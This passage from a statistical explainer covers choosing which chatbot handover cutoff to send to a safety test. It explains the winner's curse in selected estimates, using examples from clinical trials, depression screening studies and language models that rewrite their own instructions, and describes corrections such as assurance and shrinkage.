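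They also give a theoretical argument for the penalty, based on regret, which is how far the chosen option falls short of the best one available. If the developer picks the option with the highest estimate, the guarantee on regret depends on the noisiest option on the list, even if that option is a bad one. With a large enough penalty, the guarantee depends on how precisely the data measure the best option, or the most precisely measured one if several are tied for best.

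For the chatbot, the result depends on which standard error the developer uses. With a penalty of 1.645, middle has the highest bound (0.24) using the standard errors for 1,600 cases, but near has the highest (0.04) using those for the 400 tuning cases. A claim about the improvement based on the tuning data should use the tuning-set standard errors, which are larger. A developer who will test the candidate later also needs to know how noisy the test will be, which is why HCPI and CSPI use the test set's size.

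*StepCOPS* (2026) includes a rule similar to HCPI's for choosing among language-model policies. It selects the candidate with the highest average among those whose lower bound clears a set floor. Its bounds are actual simultaneous bounds, while HCPI uses predictions. If no candidate clears the floor, the developer keeps the baseline or makes no choice, whereas HCPI still sends its best remaining candidate to the test. Sending it has no downside if the test data already exist and have no other use.

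Investigators in clinical trials make a similar choice when they decide partway through which patients to keep enrolling. *A Unified Adaptive Enrichment Design for Power Enhancement* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists the objectives that such designs commonly use. One is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which would favour near. Another is the effect multiplied by the group's share of patients, which for a cutoff is the estimated improvement and would favour far. The paper's own design maximises the effect relative to its standard deviation, minus a penalty that grows as the enrolled patients become less like the original population. Without a restraint like this, an objective based on statistical power can favour a group that is easy to study over one that is large enough to matter.

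Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, tested an even simpler approach, which sends the policy with the highest estimate to the safety test and ignores its chance of passing. In their simulations, this did better than two versions of HCPI and their own method when there were 500 cases or fewer. With 1,000 or more, their own method did best. This suggests that predictions of passing may be too noisy to help when data are very scarce, but it is weak evidence about the choice rule because the versions of HCPI also used different confidence bounds.

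### What the product stands for

If the developer tests a cutoff $c$, there are two possible results. The cutoff passes with probability $P(c)$ and changes the average outcome by $\tau(c)$, or it fails and the baseline stays, which changes nothing. The expected improvement is therefore

$$P(c)\,\tau(c) + \big(1-P(c)\big)\cdot 0 = P(c)\,\tau(c).$$

CSPI's score is a plug-in estimate of this quantity. The middle cutoff scores 0.47, which is the predicted average gain in points per case if a developer ran the test many times and counted failures as zero.

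The product is the right objective if the developer can test only one candidate, cares about the average gain, and loses nothing by failing. A large company that tunes hundreds of cutoffs on data it already holds nearly meets these conditions. Some of its tests will fail, but the gains from those that pass will make up for them.

If every estimated gain is negative, every product is negative too, and the rule chooses the cutoff whose product is closest to zero. This cutoff may look so harmful that it has almost no chance of passing. The safety test still limits the risk, but the developer would do better to keep the baseline. If the baseline is among the candidates, the rule will choose it, because its product is exactly zero.

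### When failing has a cost

A failed test can cost time, money or data. Suppose failure costs the equivalent of $k$ points for each case that the new cutoff would have handled. The expected result becomes

$$P(c)\,\tau(c) - \big(1-P(c)\big)k = P(c)\,\big(\tau(c)+k\big) - k.$$

The last term is the same for every cutoff, so the developer should maximise $P(c)(\tau(c)+k)$. As $k$ grows, the differences in gain matter less, and the rule approaches choosing by pass probability alone.

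For the chatbot, near becomes a better choice than middle only when the penalty for a failed test, $k$, reaches about 3.5 points per future case. If the cutoff would govern 10,000 future cases, that is a penalty of 35,000 points, compared with an expected gain of about 4,700 from testing middle. The penalty has to be this large because middle is already so likely to pass that making failure rarer gains little. With 400 test cases instead of 1,600, middle would be slightly more likely to fail than to pass, and near would become the better choice at a penalty of about 0.46 points per case.

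Data can be the main thing a test uses up. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) describes companies that have many untested ideas and a limited pool of users, each of whom can take part in only one test at a time. A failed test takes up users that another team could have used to test a different idea. The developer's test set is limited in a similar way, because a second test on the same 1,600 cases needs a stricter bound.

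If the developer pays the same cost for every candidate, whether it passes or fails, that cost leaves the ranking unchanged and only determines whether testing is worthwhile at all. Drug development is an example, with a small phase II trial serving as the tuning set and a larger phase III trial as the test. *Optimal designs for phase II/III drug development programs* (Erdmann, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) models a company that weighs the expected income from a successful drug against the cost of both trials. In the paper's illustration, phase III costs 15 million dollars plus 100,000 dollars per patient, and success brings in at least 100 million. The company can stop after phase II if the results are not promising enough. *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies* (2016) also finds that such settings can determine whether any trial is better than none.

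If the developer can collect fresh data and try again after a failed test, failing is worth more than the zero that the product $P(c)\tau(c)$ assigns to it. If the prospect of a later gain is worth $w$ points per case, the developer should instead maximise $P(c)(\tau(c)-w)$, which favours candidates with a larger gain but a lower chance of passing. For the chatbot, the far candidate scores higher than the middle one once $w$ reaches about 0.30.

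The reward for passing may also differ from the improvement itself. Erdmann and colleagues count a significant phase III result as a success even if it is a false positive, because approval brings in the money. *Recent advances in methodology for clinical trials in small populations* (2018) computes one utility for the sponsor, based on a trial's net present value, and another for society, based on the expected health benefit adjusted for the trial's cost. A product team that earns a bonus for each change it ships is in the sponsor's position. If the estimates are right, the team would do best for itself by testing the near cutoff, but the chatbot's users would gain more on average from the middle one.

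### When the tuning estimate is wrong

All of these calculations use the tuning estimates as if they were the true values. CSPI multiplies the estimated improvement by a pass probability that also depends on that estimate, so an estimate that is too high inflates both factors.

The table shows what would happen if each candidate's true improvement were one tuning-set standard error below its estimate. For any one candidate, the estimate is at least that much too high about 16% of the time. The pass probability is especially sensitive to this error because one tuning-set standard error equals two test-set standard errors, so the number inside $\Phi$ falls by two. For the middle candidate, it falls from 1.52 to −0.48, and the pass probability falls from 94% to 32%.

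| Candidate | Predicted product | True improvement | True pass probability | True expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| Middle | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Far | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Middle would still be an improvement, but the developer would usually fail to prove it, and the expected gain from testing it would be about an eighth of the prediction. Near would have been the better candidate. Estimates that are too low do not offset this, because a pass probability of 94% has little room to rise. The plug-in formula does not account for uncertainty in the estimate, but the developer can correct the pass probability for it.

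Choosing by pass probability alone is most likely to go wrong with cutoffs that affect very few cases. Suppose a cutoff hands over the top 1% of cases, four of the 400 in the tuning set, and a human makes no difference to them. Each case contributes +10 or −10 points depending on the coin flip. One time in 16, all four contributions are positive. The estimated improvement is only 0.10, but the estimated spread is so small that the plug-in pass probability is 0.99, slightly above that of near. The true pass probability is about 5%. CSPI's rule would not choose this cutoff, because its product is only 0.10. A developer who ranks by pass probability should therefore require a minimum number of affected cases. *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies*, whose approximations also need enough patients, sets a minimum of 50 per treatment arm in its numerical examples.

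Thomas and colleagues warn that with few data their own rule tends to find a policy that looks excellent and seems certain to pass, but then fails the test. Cho and colleagues call their predicted chances of passing "overly optimistic" when the tuning set is small. The cutoff with the highest score is also more likely than the others to have an estimate that is too high, so it falls short of its prediction more often than the standard error alone would suggest.

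## Why the best-looking cutoff is overrated

The estimate for a cutoff is unbiased if the developer fixed that cutoff before looking at the data, meaning that overestimates and underestimates balance out over many tuning sets. But if the developer estimates several cutoffs and keeps the one with the highest estimate, that estimate is too high on average, because a cutoff is more likely to be chosen when chance has raised its estimate. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*, a name from auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever most overestimates the prize. Decision analysts call it the *optimizer's curse*.

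### How unbiased estimates give a biased winner

Let $c_{\text{best}}$ be the cutoff with the largest true improvement and $c_{\text{win}}$ the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof of the bias, following a 2006 paper by the decision analysts Smith and Winkler:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(c_{\text{win}})] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\hat\tau(c_{\text{best}})] \;=\; \tau(c_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[\tau(c_{\text{win}})].$$

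The first inequality holds because the winner's estimate is at least as high as every other estimate, including the best cutoff's. The equality holds because the best cutoff is the same on every tuning set, so its estimate is unbiased. The last inequality holds because no cutoff is truly better than the best one. On average, the winner's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true improvement, and the two averages are equal only if the best cutoff always has the highest estimate.

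The chain contains two different overstatements, which Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate. The winner's estimate can be too high compared with what the winner will really deliver, or compared with what the best cutoff would have delivered. The difference between the two is the regret from choosing the wrong cutoff:

$$\big[\hat\tau(c_{\text{win}}) - \tau(c_{\text{win}})\big] - \big[\hat\tau(c_{\text{win}}) - \tau(c_{\text{best}})\big] = \tau(c_{\text{best}}) - \tau(c_{\text{win}}).$$

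A developer preparing a safety test needs to know the first overstatement, because the test measures the cutoff that the developer actually sends.

Despite this bias, the cutoff with the highest estimate is still the best guess if all the estimates are equally noisy. In simulations, Berman and colleagues found that uncorrected estimates did well at keeping regret low. But the developer also uses the size of the estimate to predict whether the cutoff will pass and how much it will gain, and those predictions will be too optimistic.

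The size of the bias is easiest to work out when all $K$ candidates have the same true improvement and independent normal errors with the same standard error. The winner's estimate is then too high by $\kappa_K$ standard errors on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal variables. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a general formula for the expected value at each rank, which for the largest becomes

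$$\kappa_K = K\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{K-1}\,dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The largest value is $x$ if one of the $K$ variables equals $x$ and the other $K-1$ fall below it.

| Candidates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overstatement, in standard errors | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 |

The overestimate of the best-looking cutoff grows fastest over the first few candidates. Going from one candidate to three adds 0.85 standard errors, while going from 20 to 100 adds only 0.64.

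### Twenty cutoffs with no effect

Suppose a company runs 20 support chatbots for unrelated products, and the developer is considering one new cutoff for each, none of which has any effect. The chatbots share no cases, so the errors in the estimates are independent. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 points on the tuning data and 0.25 on the test data, the same ratio as in the single-chatbot example. The developer can test only one cutoff and picks the one with the highest tuning estimate.

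That estimate averages 1.87 × 0.5, or about 0.93 points. This is 3.7 test-set standard errors above zero, so the plug-in pass probability, which treats the estimate as the true gain, is 98%. The true pass probability is 5%, because the cutoff has no effect and the test cases are new. Multiplying the estimated gain by the plug-in pass probability gives an expected gain of 0.92 points, when the true expected gain is zero.

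An ordinary tuning set can produce this error. The highest of the 20 estimates gives a plug-in pass probability above 90% on about 77% of tuning sets, compared with about 7% for a single cutoff fixed in advance.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

Real candidates usually differ in their true improvements, and then part of the winner's lead over the others is genuine. Suppose the true improvements vary around their average with standard deviation $s$, the estimates have independent errors with standard error $e$, and both are normal. The estimates then have a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{s^2+e^2}$, and the winner's estimate exceeds the average candidate's by $\kappa_K\sigma$ on average. This lead splits into two parts:

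$$\kappa_K\,\sigma = \underbrace{\kappa_K\,\frac{s^2}{\sigma}}_{\text{real}} + \underbrace{\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sigma}}_{\text{noise}}.$$

On average, a share $h^2 = s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the best-looking cutoff's lead over the average candidate is real, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true performance and $e$ is the standard deviation of the chance error in their estimates. If $s$ and $e$ are equal, half of the lead is real.

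Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, prove a version of this formula and point out that it is the *breeder's equation*, $R = h^2S$. If a farmer breeds only from the cows with the highest milk yields, those cows exceed the herd average by $S$. Their daughters exceed it by only $R$, because some of the chosen cows just had a good year. Hu and Tang's version also allows for an error that all candidates share, such as a mistake in measuring the baseline. Such an error shifts every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which candidate wins, and it averages zero on fresh data.

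The next table applies the formula to 20 candidates.

| Standard deviation of true improvements | Standard error | Winner's measured lead | Real part | Noise part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

With four times as many tuning cases, the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.25. If the true improvements have a standard deviation of 0.25, the part of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate that comes from noise then drops from 0.84 to 0.33 points. Its true lead rises from 0.21 to 0.33 points, although its measured lead is smaller.

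Adding candidates raises the noise part and the real part of the winner's measured lead over the average candidate in the same proportion. If true scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and measured scores have a standard error of 0.50, going from 5 candidates to 20 raises the noise part from 0.52 to 0.84 and the real part from 0.13 to 0.21. A longer list makes the winner both more overrated and better, if the added candidates are as good on average as the old ones.

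Smith and Winkler studied the same effect with three options whose true values were evenly spaced. Each estimate had a standard error of one. Their 2006 paper understated the bias because of a simulation error, and Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, published new figures:

| Gap between neighbouring true values, in standard errors | Average overstatement | Chance of choosing the best option |
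|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard error, the decision maker chooses correctly almost three times out of four, but the winner's estimate is too high by more than half a standard error on average. The original paper put this overestimate at 0.22. Both gaps between the chatbot's three estimates are smaller than the middle cutoff's standard error on the tuning set. If the true gaps are similar, the chatbot's case is near the top of this table, where the bias is large.

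Hu and Tang checked their formula on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instruction. In one set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every version on 600 questions that the model never used for choosing. They then repeatedly split these questions into a small set for picking the best version and a remainder for measuring its real lead. When they picked on 16 questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's measured lead was real, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings, the share implied by the normal formula differed from the observed share by 0.064 on average. The formula was too optimistic where a few rewrites did very badly, because such rewrites increase the spread of true effects without making the winner's lead more reliable.

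They also checked the formula against 72 first-round changes that models had adopted on small question sets, using a spread of true effects estimated in a separate pilot. With 16 questions, the measured gains were too high by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and the formula predicted 9.0. With 64 questions, they were too high by 3.2 points, and the formula predicted 3.8. The predictions were off by several points in some individual settings, so the formula is more useful for judging the typical size of the bias than for correcting one result.

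The predictions for adopted changes are larger than the formula for the winner alone gives, because the models adopted a change only if it scored better than the current instruction. Such a filter produces a bias even with a single candidate. Hu and Tang give the example of a change whose true effect is one standard error below zero. If a developer keeps the change only when its estimated effect is positive, the estimates for kept changes are too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average. HCPI's choice rule filters too, because it first looks for cutoffs with a positive predicted bound.

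### Why neighbouring cutoffs are less overrated

The 20 chatbots had independent errors, but the estimates for different cutoffs on a single score share some of their noise. This is because the cutoffs are nested, so a lower one hands over every case that a higher one does, plus some more.

Suppose the developer sorts the cases by score and divides them into 20 equal groups. The first cutoff hands over only the top group, the second hands over the top two, and so on until the last hands over every case. If a handover has no effect, each group adds an independent error with an average of zero. The estimate is then a running total of these errors, so it moves like a random walk as the cutoff falls.

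If the noise is equal in every group, and one cutoff hands over a share $p$ and another a larger share $q$, their errors have a correlation of $\sqrt{p/q}$. The correlation is 0.5 for the near and middle cutoffs, 0.67 for middle and far, and 0.33 for near and far.

A random walk of this kind has a limited expected maximum. As the developer adds more cutoffs between the same two ends, the expected maximum approaches

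$$\sqrt{2/\pi}\;\mathrm{SE}_{\text{full}} \approx 0.80\;\mathrm{SE}_{\text{full}},$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{\text{full}}$ is the standard error of the estimate for handing over every case. If that standard error is 0.5, the winner's estimate averages at most about 0.40 points, compared with 0.93 for 20 independent cutoffs. With exactly 20 evenly spaced cutoffs it averages about 0.33. Independent errors have no such ceiling, so every additional candidate makes the winner look better.

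The reduction comes partly from the smaller standard errors of the cutoffs close to the baseline and partly from the shared noise. If none of the chatbot's three candidates had any effect, the highest of their estimates would average 0.28 points with their different standard errors and independent errors. The noise they share because the cutoffs are nested lowers that average to 0.21.

This is still enough to mislead the developer. If the cutoff that hands over every case wins with an estimate of 0.40, its plug-in pass probability is 48%, almost ten times the true 5%. Choosing by pass probability instead of estimated gain doesn't remove the bias. If near, middle and far had no effect, the highest of their three signal-to-noise ratios would average 0.59 on the tuning set. An improvement of that size would have twice the ratio on the test set, giving a plug-in pass probability of about 32%.

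The position of the highest estimate can also mislead the developer. When there is no true effect, the estimates across many evenly spaced cutoffs behave like a random walk, which tends to peak near its beginning or end. The peak falls in the first tenth of the range about 20% of the time, in the last tenth equally often, and in the middle tenth only about 6% of the time. A developer who finds the highest estimate at the most extreme cutoff has therefore learned little about whether a drastic change is better than a moderate one.

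The limit applies to cutoffs on one score with one baseline. A developer who also compares several risk scores, or sets a separate cutoff for each language, adds candidates that share much less noise. The expected maximum then moves closer to the figures for independent errors.

### Noisy candidates and rare outcomes

Cutoffs with noisier estimates are chosen too often, because a noisy estimate is more likely to be very high. Suppose nine cutoffs have no effect, and each is estimated with a standard error of 0.25 points. A tenth lowers the average outcome by 0.25 points, but its estimate has a standard error of 1 point. If the errors are independent, the tenth cutoff has the highest estimate about 27% of the time, compared with about 8% for each of the others. The developer would therefore choose the worst cutoff more often than any other, and would expect an average gain of about 1 point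 when choosing it.

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill, in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection*, call a method for choosing between policies unfair if it can choose a worse policy more often than the best one. They show that this can happen even with only two policies and unbiased estimates. In their examples, the cause is skew in the estimates. Greater noise alone cannot cause it in the two-policy case, because the better policy is chosen at least half the time when both estimates have symmetric errors.

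In the simplest example, one policy always earns a small reward $r$. The other earns 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise nothing, where $r < p < 1/2$. The second policy is better on average. But if each policy is tried only once, the first will look better more than half the time, because the second will usually earn nothing.

Doroudi and colleagues also built a task in which an agent moves along a chain of ten states. Going left earns 1 point and returns the agent to the start. Going right earns nothing until the agent reaches the last state, where each further move to the right earns 10. The past data came from an agent that chose its direction by coin flip for 200 steps, so it seldom reached the end of the chain. They used these data to compare a policy that nearly always goes left with a much better one that nearly always goes right. With 1,000 recorded runs, an unbiased inverse-propensity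 estimate was higher for the worse policy about 60% of the time. A version that divides by the sum of the weights, which usually reduces noise but adds some bias, was higher for the worse policy about 95% of the time.

The better policy's estimate was far too low in most samples and enormously too high in a few, so the policy usually lost the comparison even though its estimate was unbiased. The chatbot's weights are too small to cause this, but rare outcomes can. If we reverse the signs in the earlier example of rare large losses, a handover loses 0.1 points in 199 cases out of 200 and gains 30 points in the other, for an average gain of about 0.05 points. The near cutoff affects about 40 of the 400 tuning cases, and in about 82% of tuning sets, none of those 40 would have the large gain. The developer would then see only small losses and drop a cutoff that is better than the baseline.

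### Cutoffs from small diagnostic studies

The best direct evidence on overrated cutoffs comes from medicine, where researchers often use the same patients to choose a test's cutoff and to measure its accuracy. They usually choose the cutoff with the highest *Youden index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag.

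In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) measured the resulting bias on real data. They pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, including 4,541 with major depression. They treated this pool as the whole population, in which the best cutoff was a score of 8 or higher. They then drew 1,000 simulated studies at each of four sizes, chose the best cutoff in each study, and compared its measured accuracy with the true accuracy of the population's best cutoff. The table gives the average overstatement in percentage points, and the last column is the sum of the two before it.

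| People per study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 7.0 |
| 200 | 4.9 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.8 | −0.6 | 1.2 |

When Levis and colleagues instead used the cutoff of 8 in every simulated study, the average accuracy was close to the true value at all four sample sizes. The bias therefore came from choosing the cutoff on the same data used to measure accuracy, rather than from small samples alone. The chosen cutoffs also varied widely. With 100 people, they ranged from 2 to 21, and only 17% of studies found the right one. With 1,000 people, they ranged from 5 to 11, and 33% of studies found it.

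Sensitivity estimates were distorted most because only about one person in ten had depression, so a study of 100 people measures sensitivity on about ten patients. A chatbot cutoff that affects few cases has the same problem.

The figures for the Youden index are a lower limit on how far the studies overstated their own cutoffs. Levis and colleagues compared each study's estimate with the true index of the best cutoff. A study that chose a different cutoff has a lower true index, and the difference between the two true indexes, which Berman and colleagues call regret, adds to its overstatement.

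With 100 people, the standard error of the Youden index at the best cutoff is about 13 points, so the overstatement of 7.0 points is roughly half a standard error. Ten equally good candidates with independent errors would give an expected overstatement of 1.54 standard errors. The overstatement here is probably much smaller because the questionnaire's cutoffs are nested and differ in their true accuracy. Between 100 and 1,000 people, the standard error falls to about a third and the overstatement to about a sixth, as one would expect if larger samples also make it easier to tell poor cutoffs from good ones.

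Levis and colleagues summarise an earlier analysis of the same kind, which used a questionnaire for depression around childbirth and data from 13,255 people. In that analysis, studies of 100 people overstated sensitivity by 7 percentage points and studies of 1,000 by 1 point. Simulations with invented test scores had already shown the same pattern. In one, the true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%, but studies of 40 people estimated them at about 90% and studies of 200 at about 86%.

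### What the bias costs

Without separate test data, the bias makes the decision unsafe, because the luck that ranked a cutoff first also makes the evidence for it look strong. This happened in the hostile simulation by Cho and colleagues. Clinical researchers take a similar risk. Levis and colleagues cite a review of 172 studies of depression questionnaires, with a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. In 76% of these studies, the best cutoff differed from the standard one, and in 40% of that group, the researchers recommended using their own cutoff instead. Many of those recommendations may reflect chance, since the best cutoff varies between studies of this size even when they all draw on the same population.

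An untouched test set still protects the developer from adopting a harmful cutoff, but the bias leads to more failed tests. Suppose that one of the company's 20 cutoffs improves the average outcome by 0.5 points, while the other 19 still have no effect. The helpful cutoff would pass 64% of the time if the developer tested it. But it has the highest estimate on only about 23% of tuning sets, and in the other 77% of runs the developer tests a cutoff that has no effect. The helpful cutoff is therefore both chosen and passed in only about 15% of runs.

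The developer may also misread the failure. If none of the 20 cutoffs has an effect, the best-looking cutoff's estimate falls from an average of 0.93 points on the tuning set to zero on the test set. A developer who expected a 98% chance of passing might conclude that the users had changed or that the test data were faulty, although a drop of this size would be expected from chance alone.

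## Correcting the estimates before choosing a cutoff

The estimate for a chosen cutoff tends to be too high, so the developer can correct the tuning estimates before deciding what to test. The four main corrections are averaging the pass probability over the uncertainty in the estimate, shrinking the estimate towards a value expected beforehand, widening the margin in the predicted lower bound, and limiting how far a candidate may be from the baseline. The safety guarantee depends only on the test set, so it holds without these corrections. A correction can improve the developer's forecast of the test result, and some corrections also change which cutoff the developer tests.

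### Averaging over the uncertainty in the estimate

The plug-in pass probability assumes that the true improvement equals the tuning estimate. Planners of clinical trials often make a similar assumption. They pick a plausible treatment effect and enrol enough patients to have an 80% or 90% chance of detecting an effect of that size. This chance is called the trial's *power*. *Assurance in clinical trial design* (O'Hagan, Stevens and Campbell, 2005) argues that power is a poor guide to a trial's chance of success because the true effect is uncertain. Erdmann and colleagues put the failure rate of phase III drug trials at about 45%, far above the 10% or 20% expected if the assumed effects were right.

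The alternative is to average the chance of success over all the effects that are plausible:

$$A(c) = \int \Pr(\text{pass}\mid\tau)\;\pi(\tau)\,d\tau,$$

where $\pi(\tau)$ is a probability distribution that describes what the planner believes about the true effect. Trial statisticians call this average the *assurance*. *Adaptive clinical trial design with delayed treatment effects using elicited prior distributions* (2025) credits the idea to Spiegelhalter and the name to O'Hagan, and applies it to treatments whose benefit takes time to appear.

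The simplest choice for the chatbot is a *flat prior*, which means that before seeing the tuning data the developer considers every size of improvement equally plausible. After the tuning data, the true improvement is then normally distributed around $\hat\tau(c)$ with the tuning-set standard error. The result on the test set varies around that unknown true value with the test-set standard error. Adding the two variances gives

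$$A(c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\tau(c)/\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}(c) - z_{1-\gamma}}{\sqrt{1+n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{tune}}}}\right).$$

The numerator is the same as in the plug-in formula. With 1,600 test cases and 400 tuning cases, the developer divides it by $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24.

| Candidate | Plug-in, 1,600 test cases | Assurance, 1,600 | Assurance, 6,400 | Assurance, unlimited test data |
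|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Middle | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Far | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

The last column is the probability, given the tuning data, that the cutoff is better than the baseline at all. The assurance cannot exceed this probability, however much test data there is, but the plug-in probability can.

The formula applies when the test uses a normal bound. For other tests, the developer can draw a true effect from the distribution, simulate a test under that effect, repeat this many times, and count the passes. *Adaptive clinical trial design* does this for a survival model with no closed formula.

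Because the divisor is the same for every candidate, this correction never changes their ranking by pass probability. It can change their ranking by CSPI's product, which is the pass probability times the estimated gain. With 6,400 test cases, the far candidate has the highest plug-in product, but the product using the assurance is 0.44 for the middle candidate and 0.42 for the far one.

That product is also no longer the expected gain. A cutoff is more likely to pass if its true improvement is large, so the cutoffs that pass are better on average than their tuning estimates suggest. Averaging $P(c)\,\tau(c)$ over the flat prior's distribution gives 0.29 for near, 0.47 for middle and 0.50 for far. Far comes first because its estimate is so imprecise that a very large improvement remains possible, while a bad result would only mean that it fails the test. But this argument relies on the flat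 prior, which gives far about a 17% chance of improving the average outcome by more than one point. Few developers would believe that of a cutoff with an estimated gain of 0.55.

The flat prior also fails to correct for selection. The best-looking of the 20 useless cutoffs has an average estimate of 0.93 points, which gives an assurance of about 82%. This is lower than the plug-in value of 98% but far above the true probability of 5%. Dividing by 2.24 moves every forecast towards 50%, which wrongly raises the forecasts for weak candidates. If the developer fixes one useless cutoff in advance, its plug-in pass probability averages 23% over many tuning sets, and its assurance averages 29%.

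Trial designers face the same problem when they choose among several doses. According to *Bayesian dose selection design for a binary outcome*, picking the best dose biases its estimated effect upwards, and this bias is hard to remove and its size is hard to predict. The paper still treats the inflated probability of success as useful for decisions, provided that the trial's properties are transparent.

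### Shrinking the estimates

A prior that is not flat can correct for selection. Suppose the developer expects the true improvements of cutoffs like these to vary around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $s$. If both the improvements and the errors are normal, the best guess for one cutoff is

$$\tilde\tau(c) = \mu + h^2\big(\hat\tau(c)-\mu\big), \qquad h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{tune}}(c)^2}.$$

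The developer keeps a share $h^2$ of the distance between the estimate and the prior mean. This is the same share that determines how much of a winner's lead is real. The remaining uncertainty about the true improvement has variance $h^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{tune}}(c)^2$, and the pass probability becomes

$$\tilde P(c) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tilde\tau(c) - z_{1-\gamma}\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}(c)}{\sqrt{h^2\,\mathrm{SE}_{\text{tune}}(c)^2+\mathrm{SE}_{\text{test}}(c)^2}}\right).$$

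With a prior mean of zero and a prior standard deviation of 0.25, $h^2$ is 0.2 for each of the 20 useless cutoffs. Multiplying the winner's estimate of 0.93 by 0.2 shrinks it to 0.19, and its pass probability falls to about 25%.

The forecast is still above the true 5% because the prior allows for effects that these cutoffs do not have. If the true improvements did vary with a standard deviation of 0.25, the shrunken estimates would be right on average, even for winners. Among all cutoffs with an estimate of 0.93 and this much noise, the true improvement would average 0.19. That average would be the same for a cutoff that beat 19 unrelated ones, because the others provide no information about it.

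Shrinkage also keeps noisy candidates from being chosen too often. In the earlier example with nine useless cutoffs and a harmful one whose estimate was four times as noisy, shrinking with the same prior keeps half of each of the nine estimates but only 6% of the tenth. The harmful cutoff would be chosen only if its original estimate were at least about 8.5 times the highest of the other nine.

For the chatbot, the result depends heavily on the prior. The table compares two priors, both with a mean of zero. Under the first, the average improvement has a standard deviation of 0.25 for every cutoff. Under the second, the average benefit *per case handed over* has a standard deviation of 1 point, so the average improvement has a standard deviation of 0.1 for the near cutoff, 0.4 for the middle one and 0.9 for the far one.

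| Candidate | Tuning estimate | Shrunken, first prior | Pass probability | Shrunken, second prior | Pass probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.35 |
| Middle | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Far | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

The expected gain from testing is highest for the near cutoff under the first prior, at 0.19 points, and for the far cutoff under the second, at 0.37. The first prior implies that the benefit per case varies by 2.5 points for the near cutoff but by only 0.28 for the far one. A developer who adopts it is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that drastic changes have little effect on each case. Both calculations also shrink each cutoff's estimate separately, although the cutoffs are nested. A more careful prior would describe the benefit in each band of scores and allow neighbouring bands to have similar benefits.

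### Where a prior can come from

The prior can come from earlier data. A company that has already tested many cutoffs can use the spread of their measured improvements, after subtracting the part due to noise. *Assurance Methods for designing a clinical trial with a delayed treatment effect* (2023) describes the equivalent for drug trials, where planners start with a weak prior and update it with the phase II results. According to the paper, this approach can leave out other relevant knowledge, and it becomes difficult if the earlier trial measured a different effect from the one of interest now. For example, results from a chatbot for billing questions may be of little use in estimating effects for one that handles medical appointments. The main alternative is to ask experts what effects they consider plausible and turn their answers into a distribution.

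The developer can also estimate $s$ from the candidates themselves, by subtracting the variance that noise would produce from the variance of their tuning estimates. Three candidates are too few for this. The variance of 0.30, 0.50 and 0.55 is 0.0175, but noise alone would produce about 0.067, even after allowing for the noise that nested cutoffs share. The estimate of $s^2$ is therefore negative, which would suggest that the three cutoffs have the same true improvement. Even twenty independent candidates can be too few. If their true improvements had a standard deviation of 0.25 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the estimate of $s^2$ would be negative on about 29% of tuning sets.

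Hu and Tang tried this method on language models that rewrite their own instructions. They estimated $h^2$ from the scores of the rewrites and used it to shrink each winner's measured lead over the other rewrites in its round. When they chose winners using 16 questions, the winners' average lead differed from its value on held-out questions by 5.0 percentage points before shrinking and by at most 0.6 points afterwards. The correction was much less reliable for a single run than for the average. The estimate of $h^2$, which must lie between zero and one, had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 across runs.

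Their model also corrects for the error that all candidates share. It multiplies a candidate's lead over the average candidate by one shrinkage factor and the average candidate's distance from the prior mean by another. The second factor is smaller when the shared error is large, because comparing candidates with each other cannot reveal that error.

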